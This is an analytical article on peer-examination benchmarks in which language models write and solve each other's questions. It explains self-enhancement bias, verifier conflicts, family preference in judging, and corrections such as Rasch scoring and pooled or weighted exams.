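In *The Token Games*, a puzzle is a short computer program that takes a value and returns true or false, and solving it means finding a value that makes it return true. One puzzle by Gemini 3.1 Pro required positive whole numbers *u* and *v* such that *u*² − 61*v*² = 1, with *v* greater than 10¹⁷. Running the program checks an answer, so the contest needs no judge or answer key. Any value that works is accepted, even if the puzzle was written with a different one in mind. DeepSeek V3.2 once built a puzzle around a twelve-digit solution, and GPT-5.5 found that 1 also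 worked.

The two models in a duel take turns as examiner. The prompt explains the rules, instructs the examiner to make its puzzle as hard as it can, and requires a sample solution. Each turn has three possible outcomes:

- If the examiner's own solution fails, the opponent scores a point without attempting the puzzle.
- If the examiner's solution works and the opponent fails, the examiner scores a point.
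- If both succeed, nobody scores.

The model with more points after 14 turns wins the duel. Each pair among the 18 models met six times, for 918 duels and 12,852 puzzles. The examiner's own solution failed on 28.2% of the puzzles. Opponents solved another 55.6%, so only 16.3% earned the examiner a point. Examiners' mistakes therefore produced 63% of all points. On Gemini's puzzle about *u* and *v*, Gemini's method was right, but it lost the turn by multiplying large numbers incorrectly.

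The table shows how six of the models did with their 714 puzzles each, and how often they solved their opponents' valid puzzles.

| Model | Own solution failed | Opponent failed | Net points as examiner | Opponents' puzzles solved | Final rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 44 | 431 | +387 | 98.9% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 273 | +204 | 97.6% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 95 | +78 | 88.5% | 6 |
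| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 13 | −10 | 69.5% | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 at low effort | 474 | 68 | −406 | 89.3% | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 370 | 83 | −287 | 72.9% | 15 |

Only eight of the 18 models gained more points than they lost as examiner. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost few points because it wrote easy puzzles, and its opponents solved 95% of them. It finished three places above the low-effort version of GPT-5.5, which was much better at solving puzzles but failed on two thirds of its own puzzles. The final ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model solves problems best.

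The examiner may still have an advantage on its own puzzles, even though a working solution earns it no point by itself. If models A and B both took an ordinary exam made up of A's puzzles, A would gain a point on B wherever A succeeded and B failed, and neither would gain where both succeeded. The duel gives the same results in these two cases. It differs only when A's own solution fails, because B then scores even if B couldn't have solved the puzzle either.

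Getting the same number of turns as examiner protects B. In the notation of the two-model swap, A leads by *L* + *a* on its own puzzles and by *L* − *b* on B's, for a total of 2*L* + *a* − *b*. The two own-question advantages cancel if they are equal, but if A is better at writing puzzles that only it can solve, the difference stays in A's total lead and counts as skill in the contest.

An examiner can also start from an answer and build the puzzle around it. For example, GPT-5.4 hid a factorisation problem in six lines of code. Multiplying two large numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product can be very hard. On the second attempt without notes, GPT-5.4 failed on 99 of the 431 puzzles that its opponents hadn't solved. Nearly a quarter of its points as examiner therefore came from puzzles that it couldn't solve without already knowing the answer. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share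 was 36%. An organiser could require the examiner to solve each puzzle again from scratch before it counts, but this would tie the puzzles more closely to the examiner's abilities.

### How skipping its own exam can help a model

When more than two models compete, the simplest way to avoid scoring them on their own questions is to average each model's scores on its rivals' exams. Bai and colleagues did this in their 2023 peer examination, in which four models also marked each other's answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks.

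| Contestant | Claude's exam | ChatGPT's exam | Bard's exam | Vicuna's exam | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | – | 98 | 100 | 96 | 98.0 |
| ChatGPT | 41 | – | 100 | 95 | 78.7 |
| Bard | 41 | 99 | – | 92 | 77.3 |
| Vicuna | 42 | 98 | 99 | – | 79.7 |

Claude appears to be about 19 points ahead of the others, almost entirely because it was the only model that didn't take Claude's exam, which had the lowest marks. On the exams that both models in a pair took, Claude led ChatGPT and Vicuna by half a point each and Bard by 1.5 points.

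Bai and colleagues attribute the low marks to Claude's strict marking, especially for coherence, and not to harder questions. The cause makes no difference to the averages. If effects add and there are *n* contestants, a model that skips its own exam gains

*h* ÷ (*n* − 1)

where *h* is the number of points by which scores on that exam fall below the average exam. Scores on Claude's exam were about 42 points below average, so Claude gained 14 points. The other three lost nearly 5 points each on average, because their own exams, which they skipped, were easier than average.

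This bias favours the examiner, even though no model answered its own questions. It also gives examiners an incentive to ask obscure questions or mark harshly, because doing so can raise their own average.

Bai and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling each exam so that its highest score became 100. The averages then ranged from 97.8 for Bard to 99.7 for Claude, and Claude's lead over the mean of the other three fell to 1 point. But rescaling magnifies small differences on exams with low top scores. Vicuna got one more full-mark answer than ChatGPT on Claude's exam, where the top score was 42, so rescaling turned that answer into 2.4 points and put Vicuna ahead of ChatGPT on average. If we instead fit the original percentages with one ability for each model and one difficulty for each exam, ChatGPT leads by 0.4 points. With 100 questions per exam, neither lead is large enough to rank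 the two models reliably.

Ranking the answers to each question avoids the problem in another way. In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models took turns setting questions for the other seven. In mathematics, the judges ranked the seven answers, giving 6 points to the best and 0 to the worst. The total number of points was therefore the same for every question, and a model gained no advantage from not answering its own hard questions. In programming, the judges gave marks out of 100, so the problem remained. o3-mini's questions were among the easiest, so leaving them out of its average probably put it at a disadvantage.

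The solving rates in *The Token Games* have the same weakness. GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of its opponents' valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 97.6%, but only GPT-5.5's rate includes GPT-5.4's puzzles, which were the hardest in the tournament. GPT-5.5 failed on 12 puzzles and GPT-5.4 on 5, so a few failures on GPT-5.4's puzzles could explain the difference. The tournament's Elo ratings are less vulnerable to this problem because the Bradley-Terry model adjusts for each opponent's strength.

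### Correcting for difficulty with the Rasch model

*MathDuels*, by Xu and colleagues (not the team that ran the translation exam), applies this kind of correction to individual problems. Each of 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems, five in each of six areas, for the others to solve. Removing 11 invalid problems left 559, on which the models made 10,062 attempts.

For a contestant of ability *s* and a problem of difficulty *d*, the Rasch model puts the probability of a correct answer at

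*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*s* − *d*)))

The fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable, with a small penalty for extreme difficulties. Without this penalty, the estimated difficulty of any problem that every model solved would fall without limit. Such problems made up 39% of the valid ones.

Suppose two models both have an ability of 1. One attempts only problems of difficulty 0 and solves 73% of them. The other attempts equal numbers of problems of difficulty 0 and difficulty 2, and solves 73% of the easier ones and 27% of the harder ones, for an average of 50%. The Rasch model still assigns both the same ability, because each solved as many of the problems it attempted as expected for an ability of 1. A model therefore doesn't raise its estimated ability by skipping its own hard problems.

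Only differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so the researchers set one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, at 1500. They also converted the scale so that one unit equals about 174 rating points. GPT-5.4 was the best solver at 2268, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2214. This difference means that GPT-5.4 has a 76% chance of solving a problem that Gemini has a 70% chance of solving.

The correction is smaller with 19 contestants than with four. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, and the other models solved 62.9% of them. Average success in the six areas ranged from 82.5% to 92.2%, so Gemini's exam was between 20 and 29 points harder than average. Skipping it would have added 1.1 to 1.6 points to Gemini's uncorrected score, according to the formula for skipped exams.

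The Rasch model would also have corrected for Claude's strict marking in 2023 if Claude was equally strict with all its rivals. An examiner that marks one rival more harshly than the others would still lower that rival's estimated ability.

### A contestant as verifier

A corrected score still depends on a correct answer key. In *MathDuels*, the examiner supplies the key, and a program checks whether each contestant's answer is mathematically equivalent to it. If any contestant gives a different answer, a verifier examines the problem, the key, and the contestants' answers and reasoning, and can exclude the problem as invalid or replace the key. For instance, DeepSeek V3.2 supplied a wrong key for a functional analysis problem it had written, and the verifier replaced it with the answer that 15 of 17 solvers had found.

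The verifier, GPT-5.4, was also a contestant. If it makes the same mistake when solving and verifying a problem, its own wrong answer can become the answer key. To test this, Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, another contestant. The two verifiers' decisions on whether to exclude a problem matched 97.5% of the time.

That figure is weak evidence that the two verifiers share a standard, because GPT-5.4 excluded only 11 of the 570 problems in the main run. At the same rate, it would have excluded about 8 of the 414, so a verifier that excluded nothing would have agreed with GPT-5.4 98% of the time. The two real verifiers disagreed about roughly 10 problems, so they may have had quite different ideas of what makes a problem invalid.

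Their agreement on the correct answer is better evidence. They chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems both kept and differed on only two. Each was wrong on one of those, and both corrected themselves when given two more attempts. Changing the verifier would therefore probably have little effect on the ratings, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models share.

An organiser can avoid the conflict of interest by using judges from outside the contest. In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran 3,600 rounds between ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, with three models from other developers as judges. In each round, one model acted as examiner and submitted a question, an answer and a way of checking it. All three judges had to accept these before the opponent saw the question. The examiner lost a point if its question was rejected. The opponent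 gained a point if it answered correctly, and the examiner usually gained one if it didn't.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of its opponents' questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. Its ability to solve problems was a poor guide to its ability to write valid ones. Some rejected questions had calculations that contradicted the submitted answer, and others depended on the version of a programming language but didn't specify it. The judges may also have been wrong, and Chen and colleagues have not yet had experts systematically check the judges' decisions.

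### Making the questions hard

Rewarding hard questions does not guarantee that models will write them. Xu and colleagues compared three ways of prompting four of the strongest examiners in *MathDuels*. When a model wrote a problem in one step, the others got it wrong 5.1% of the time. The error rate was 9.5% when the model first wrote its own instructions for creating a hard problem, and 25.0% when it also revised the problem to make it harder.

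Aggressive wording in the prompt seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues repeated their contest with a prompt that left out the current score, the language about attacking weaknesses and the instruction to keep raising the difficulty. Examiners defeated their opponents in 8.0% of rounds, compared with 7.4% under the full prompt, and the rankings from the two prompts had a correlation of 0.964. The shorter prompt still contained the scoring rules, so this experiment can't show what happens when models don't know they are competing.

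Seeing the results of earlier turns may also help examiners write harder puzzles. In *The Token Games*, both models see the previous puzzles and outcomes. Opponents solved 84% of the valid puzzles from the first turn and 74% of those from the last. Examiners also made more mistakes as the puzzles got harder, and the share of puzzles on which their own solution failed rose from 22.5% to 27.7% over the same turns.

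The penalty for mistakes affects how much risk an examiner should take. In *The Token Games*, an examiner whose solutions work 90% of the time breaks even only if its opponents fail on 11% of its valid puzzles. A trivial puzzle avoids the risk and leads to a draw. *MathDuels* penalizes mistakes less. It gives each model an author rating, the average difficulty of the problems it wrote. If the examiner answered its own problem incorrectly, the problem counts for no more than the average difficulty of those it answered correctly. For example, if that average is 1400 and the examiner gets its own 1900-difficulty problem wrong, the problem counts as 1400 and leaves the rating unchanged. *MathDuels* drops invalid problems without a penalty.

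These rules encourage examiners to ask questions they can't solve, which reduces the advantage of keeping to questions they can answer. But they also make the contest rely more on its verifier. *The Token Games* doesn't need a verifier, but it can use only questions whose answers a program can check.

### Sibling models

A model that skips its own questions can still be tested on questions written by closely related models. Five of the 19 entrants in *MathDuels* came from OpenAI and four from Google. Four pairs were the same model at high and low reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 at high effort skipped the 30 problems it had written at that setting but attempted the 30 it had written at low effort.

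The same-developer test in *The Token Games* found no advantage, but most of its pairs were two different models. Two versions of one model may be closer to a model answering its own questions, where Grok 4 Fast had an advantage of about 16 points. An advantage of that size on one exam out of 18 would raise a model's overall score by about 0.9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a low-effort twin, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. However, a twin that easily solves a model's problems lowers the model's author rating, because it lowers the problems' estimated difficulty.

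Models from the same family may also judge each other. No model in *League of LLMs* graded its own answers, but the three OpenAI models gave each other's answers an average mark of 79.94 and other models' answers 70.94. This gap may reflect a preference for their own family when judging, or the OpenAI models may have written better answers. The gap for the two DeepSeek models was only 0.85 points.

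An organiser can exclude a model's answers to questions written by any model from the same developer. The Rasch model can handle the missing results if the remaining exams connect the contestants. In *MathDuels*, any OpenAI model and any Google model would still have ten exams in common. The estimates would be less precise, but closely related models would no longer be scored on each other's questions.

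### Favourite topics and author ratings

Suppose model A is unusually good at cryptography and writes many hard problems on the topic. If A skips them, they add nothing to its rating as a solver. Its rivals' ratings fall little on average, because the Rasch model attributes their shared failures to the problems' difficulty. A's choice of topic can still change the order of its rivals, since those with some skill in cryptography will do better.

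However, A's author rating will rise, so the favourite topic helps A in any ranking that combines the two ratings, as *MathDuels* does by averaging them. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3 Flash had almost equal solver ratings, 1950 and 1944, but their author ratings were 1020 and 1401, and they finished twelfth and fifth overall. At the top, Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 because its author rating was 151 points higher, although the confidence intervals of their combined ratings overlap. The solver ratings alone are a better guide to which model solves mathematics problems best.

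*MathDuels* requires each examiner to set five problems in every area, which limits how much it can favour particular topics. Without this rule, an examiner could raise its author rating by setting only discrete mathematics problems, the area with the lowest success rate. An examiner can still choose its favourite subject within each area.

Chen and colleagues let examiners choose among six subjects but reduced the reward for repeatedly exploiting one weakness. In the first eight of ten rounds, an examiner got full credit the first two times a question defeated its opponent in a subject, half a point the third time and a fifth of a point each time after that. To find out whether free choice affected the ranking, they ran a separate tournament in each subject and gave all six equal weight. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.976 with the free-choice ranking, and no model moved by more than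 one place.

This test could detect only a small part of the problem. When models chose freely, their questions as a whole were already spread almost evenly over the six subjects. Their entropy, a measure of evenness, was 2.56 bits out of a possible 2.58, so equal weighting changed little about the exam. A stronger preference for some subjects could have affected the rankings, because DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in the language tournament and eighth in humanities and social science. The test also did not cover preferences within a subject, such as favoring cryptography in programming questions.

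Chen and colleagues also found that many of the models' failures reflected real weaknesses, not just one examiner's unusual questions. They used half of the games to find the subjects in which each model had failed, then looked at its answers in the other half. On questions by a different examiner, models failed 18.3% of the time in subjects where they had failed before and 3.6% of the time in other subjects.

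## Using several examiners and correcting their questions and answer keys

When each model skips the exam it wrote, the models answer different questions, and the organiser has to correct for difficulty. The organiser can avoid this by pooling questions from several of the models into one exam, which every model answers in full, including the questions it wrote. If *T* models write equal shares of the exam, an advantage of *a* points on a model's own questions raises its total score by only *a*/*T*.

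Pooling therefore reduces the bias without removing it. Two examiners with equal advantages are still ranked correctly against each other, but both gain an advantage over a model that wrote no questions. In the invented example below, A, B and C each write a third of the exam and D writes none of it. A gains 12 points on its own questions, while B and C gain 3 points each on theirs.

| Contestant | Fair exam | A's exam | B's exam | C's exam | Pooled exam |
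| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 82 | 70 | 70 | 74 |
| B | 72 | 72 | 75 | 72 | 73 |
| C | 74 | 74 | 74 | 77 | 75 |
| D | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |

Pooling cuts A's gain from 12 points to 4, but that still lifts A from last place to second. D, the true second-best model, drops to joint last. Adding two more examiners that write equal shares of the questions and favour none of these four models would restore the correct order.

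This arithmetic assumes that each examiner's questions favour only that examiner. It fails if related models do well on each other's questions, or if several contestants make the same mistakes as an answer key.

### Silencer's three corrections

Yuan and colleagues combined pooling with corrections to each exam in a procedure called Silencer. It has one step for each of the three causes they had measured.

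1. **Subject:** Each examiner lists attributes of possible questions, such as topic or number of reasoning steps. Every examiner then sees all the lists, merges them into a new list, and writes questions to fit random combinations from it.
2. **Wording:** A randomly chosen examiner rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. **Answer key:** All the examiners answer each question and explain their reasoning. The model that wrote the question reads their answers and decides what goes in the key.

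The original examiner keeps a lot of control because it still writes the questions and makes the final decision on the answer key. It is also included in the random draw that selects which examiner rewords each question, so with three examiners it rewords a third of its own questions.

The table shows the average self-bias with each correction alone, with all three, and with all three plus pooling. All the exams use BenchMaker, the more careful of the two writing methods Yuan and colleagues tried.

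| Exam | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No corrections | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Merged topics only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Revised key only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three corrections | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Corrections and equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Corrections and weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

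The three corrections together remove about a sixth of the bias in mathematics and commonsense reasoning, and about a third in language understanding. Most of the improvement comes from pooling.

Revising the answer key has surprisingly little effect on bias in mathematics, even though wrong keys were the largest cause of bias there, because most of the mistakes remain. According to o3-mini's check, the share of correct answers rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's key improved the most, from 83.3% to 88.4%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's got slightly worse. An arbiter other than the original examiner might do better, but Yuan and colleagues report no such test.

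Rewording the questions helped in mathematics but made no difference in commonsense reasoning. Xu and colleagues warn that the model doing the rewording may introduce its own bias. Silencer shares the rewording among all the examiners, which at least spreads this risk.

### Weighting the exams

In the invented example, A's exam does most of the damage, so an organiser would want to use fewer of A's questions. Without a neutral exam, though, the organiser doesn't know which examiner is the most biased. Silencer estimates this from how well each exam agrees with the pool, using Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. The procedure is a loop:

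1. Give each of the *T* exams a weight of 1/*T*.
2. Compute each examiner's pooled score, which is the weighted average of its relative scores on all the exams.
3. For each exam, compute the correlation between the examiners' scores on that exam and their pooled scores. Replace any negative correlation with zero, then add 0.000001.
4. Divide each result by the sum of the results to get the new weights.
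5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights stop changing, then draw questions from each exam in proportion to its weight.

With the raw scores of A, B and C in the example, the loop gives almost no weight to A's exam, 47% to B's and 53% to C's. A's score falls back to 70, and A is last again. But B now scores 73.4 and overtakes D, because B's questions make up a larger share of the exam.

Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting each exam by its examiner's accuracy, or by the inverse of its estimated self-bias. They checked each rule by correlating the inverse of its weights with the self-bias measured against human-written exams. Weighting by agreement with the pool had the highest correlation, at 0.861, compared with 0.530 for estimated self-bias and 0.343 for accuracy.

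Across three subjects and two ways of writing exams, the full procedure reduced the average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the average correlation with scores on human-written exams from 0.655 to 0.833. The pooled exams had no more questions than the single-examiner ones, so the improvement didn't come from longer exams. However, pooling also averages out other quirks, such as one examiner's unusually easy questions, so only part of the increase in correlation comes from removing self-enhancement bias. In mathematics with BenchMaker, the corrections raised the correlation from 0.786 to 0.837, pooling the examiners equally raised it to 0.922, and weighting them added only another 0.017.

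Silencer uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

### How many examiners are enough

Yuan and colleagues varied the number of examiners while keeping the exam the same length. The second column below is a prediction from simple dilution, explained after the table.

| Examiners | Predicted self-bias, equal weights | Measured self-bias, equal weights | Measured self-bias, Silencer's weights | Correlation with human-written exam, Silencer's weights |
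| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.949 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.951 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.955 |

Weighting barely helps with three examiners, because the loop then calculates each correlation from only three scores. The correlation between the inverse weights and the true self-bias was 0.453 with three examiners and 0.948 with seven.

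The prediction starts from the dilution formula, *a*/*T*. The examiners also belong to the group of 16 reference models, so their gains raise the reference average by *a*/16. The measured self-bias should therefore be

*a* × (1/*T* − 1/16)

On a single corrected mathematics exam, *T* is 1 and the self-bias is 0.100, so *a* is about 0.107. This value of *a* gives the predictions in the table, which closely match the measured values.

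The second term makes the bias look smaller without making the exam fairer, because the examiners' gains appear as losses for models that wrote no questions. With seven examiners, an examiner's advantage over such a model is *a*/7, or about 0.015, almost twice the measured self-bias of 0.008. If all 16 models wrote equal shares, the average self-bias would be zero, however biased the individual exams were. An organiser should therefore also check whether the pooled exam puts contestants that wrote no questions at a disadvantage.

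### When the pool is wrong

Silencer treats the pooled result as the truth when it weights examiners, which is risky if several of them share a bias. Suppose A and B in the example come from the same developer, and each gains 12 points on questions written by either one. On A's and B's exams, A scores 82, B scores 84 and C scores 74. On C's exam, they score 70, 72 and 77. The loop starts with equal weights, but C's exam disagrees with the pooled result, so its weight falls to almost nothing. C finishes last, although it is the best model.

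Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that the loop always ends at the same weights, wherever it starts, but this example contradicts it. If the loop starts with nearly all the weight on C's exam, then A's and B's exams disagree with the pool, and C's exam keeps its weight. If it starts from equal weights, A's and B's exams prevail because they are the majority.

An exam's results can also differ from the pool's because the exam is better. If only one examiner can write questions hard enough to separate the strongest contestants, its results may look unusual, and the loop will use fewer of its questions. A small set of human-checked questions would help an organiser tell a better exam from a biased one.

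Pooling questions equally from several examiners protects an organiser from choosing a poor examiner, but it can be worse than choosing the best one. Majurski and Matuszek mixed questions from five examiners and compared the resulting ranking with the one from human-written questions. On multiple-choice questions, the pool's rank correlation was 0.91, compared with an average of 0.71 for the 13 examiners they tried individually. Only Llama-4-Maverick did better alone, at 0.92. On open-ended questions, the pool's correlation was 0.61, while Gemma-3-27B alone reached 0.85. The pool included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which tended to write long, overly easy questions, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that these weakened some of its results.

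### Why related models don't count separately

Yuan and colleagues' seven examiners came from only four model families. Two were versions of GPT-4o. Three came from the Qwen line, including DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on text from its own model. The other two were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Training a model on another model's text can pass on the other model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed this in an experiment on judging. The researchers trained copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three large models then judged contests between the copies, which the paper calls students.

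The preference leakage score measures how much judges favour their own students. If two judges each gave their own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score would be 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so the effect depends on the models.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families.

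| Who wrote the student's training text | Preference leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

In the second row, the preference stayed almost as strong when it passed through an intermediate student. The drop in the last row may be partly due to the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were older and may have judged less consistently.

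These results show that two models with different names and developers can share preferences through training text. They concern judges, so they don't show that a student does better on questions written by the model that taught it. These links are hard to detect. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Developers also rarely disclose enough about their training data for an organiser to trace the links.

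Examiners from different companies can still share mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though no public statement links the two models. Across the 71 models in that dataset, coming from the same company raised this kind of agreement by only 2.2 percentage points after controlling for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The strongest examiners, which an organiser would most like to pool, are therefore especially likely to share mistakes.

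A simple precaution is to give each developer, not each model, an equal share of the questions. This prevents a developer with several entrants from dominating the pool, but it can't remove errors that all the developers' models share.

*AutoCodeBench* (2025), a programming test, used only DeepSeek models to write and check its problems, rather than pooling several families, so that any family advantage would go to one known family. Its creators tracked scores through each stage on 3,600 problems. The checking stage, run by DeepSeek-R1, helped R1, but it also helped OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. The creators think the test may favour DeepSeek slightly, so readers can treat DeepSeek's scores with more caution than the rest. However, the creators also warn that training on other families' output makes such bias harder to measure.

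### A league that pools examiners and judges

In *League of LLMs*, Guo and colleagues have eight models share both the question writing and the grading. In each run, each model writes one question, with a reference answer, for the other seven. Every model, including the examiner, then grades all the answers except its own, so each answer gets seven grades. The final ranking averages these grades.

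Guo and colleagues ran the league five times in each subject, for 40 questions per subject. A run cost $1.87 in mathematics and $3.29 in programming. At least three people checked each question and reference answer and found none that were unsolvable or inconsistent. The rankings stayed largely the same when the judges didn't see the reference answer.

The rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.74 with established mathematics tests and 0.81 to 0.93 with programming tests, but these figures are imprecise because they cover only eight models. The researchers also describe the rankings as stable because sets of the top four models overlapped by 70.7% on average, but this is only moderate agreement, since random sets of four from eight would overlap by 50%.

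Pooling the judges limits how much one model family can raise its own scores. The OpenAI models gave each other's programming answers 9 extra points, but most of that seems to reflect quality, because the published averages imply that judges from other developers also marked those answers about 7 points higher. This leaves about 2 points for family preference. Only two of the seven grades for each OpenAI answer came from other OpenAI models, so the preference would have raised that answer's average by roughly half a point.

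Guo and colleagues also found that writing and solving questions are separate skills. In programming, o3-mini was the second-best solver, with an average score of 79.5, but its questions were among the easiest for the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong at both. The evidence is limited to five programming questions per examiner, and the difficulty measure makes strong solvers' questions look slightly harder than they are. Seven weaker models answered Gemini's questions, while seven stronger ones answered those from Qwen2.5-Max, the weakest solver, so the average score would have been about 5 points lower on Gemini's questions even if the two sets were equally hard. But this effect can't explain o3-mini's result, since it should have made o3-mini's questions look harder than average.

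An organiser should therefore test a model's questions before making it an examiner, rather than rely on its scores as a contestant. This also fits a finding by Yuan and colleagues, who compared three ways to weight each examiner's exam and found that weighting by the examiner's accuracy worked worst.

### Taking the job away from contestants

Organisers can also limit or remove the contestants' role in writing the exam. The four options below each address different causes of the bias.

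| Design | What it removes | What can remain | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An examiner that doesn't compete | The examiner's own advantage, whatever its cause | Advantages for related models | The ranking omits a model |
| Questions drawn from documents | Many key errors and some of the freedom to choose subjects | Wording and choice of details | Finding suitable documents |
| Human-written answer keys | Errors the examiner would repeat | Subject and wording | Experts' time |
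| Answers checked by machine | Key errors and biased judging | Subject, wording and avoidance of difficult questions | Only some tasks are suitable |

An outside examiner may still favor some models over others. When Xu and colleagues had three leading models rank weaker ones on Bemba translation, Qwen3-32B placed about a quarter of a rank lower on GPT-4.1's exam than on the other two. GPT-4.1 also judged the translations, so the difference could come from its questions or its judging. Using several outside examiners would reduce each one's influence but leave more models out of the ranking.

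Majurski and Matuszek saw no sign that models did better on their own document-based questions. An average run with GPT-4.1, the most expensive examiner they used, cost $16, including testing the contestants. When they checked questions by hand, all 20 biology questions relied only on the textbook, but 6 of the 20 physics questions didn't. They also say their method isn't yet suitable for testing the strongest models.

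To save money on human-written answer keys, an organiser could have several models answer every question and send experts only the questions on which the models disagree. This would miss mistakes that all the models share, so the experts should also check a random sample of the questions on which the models agree.

Machine checking suits puzzles and programs, and the rule-derived answers in *SOMA* bring a similar benefit to questions about labelled video.

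An examiner can still choose puzzles that suit it, as Grok 4 Fast's results showed, but pooling would dilute this remaining bias.
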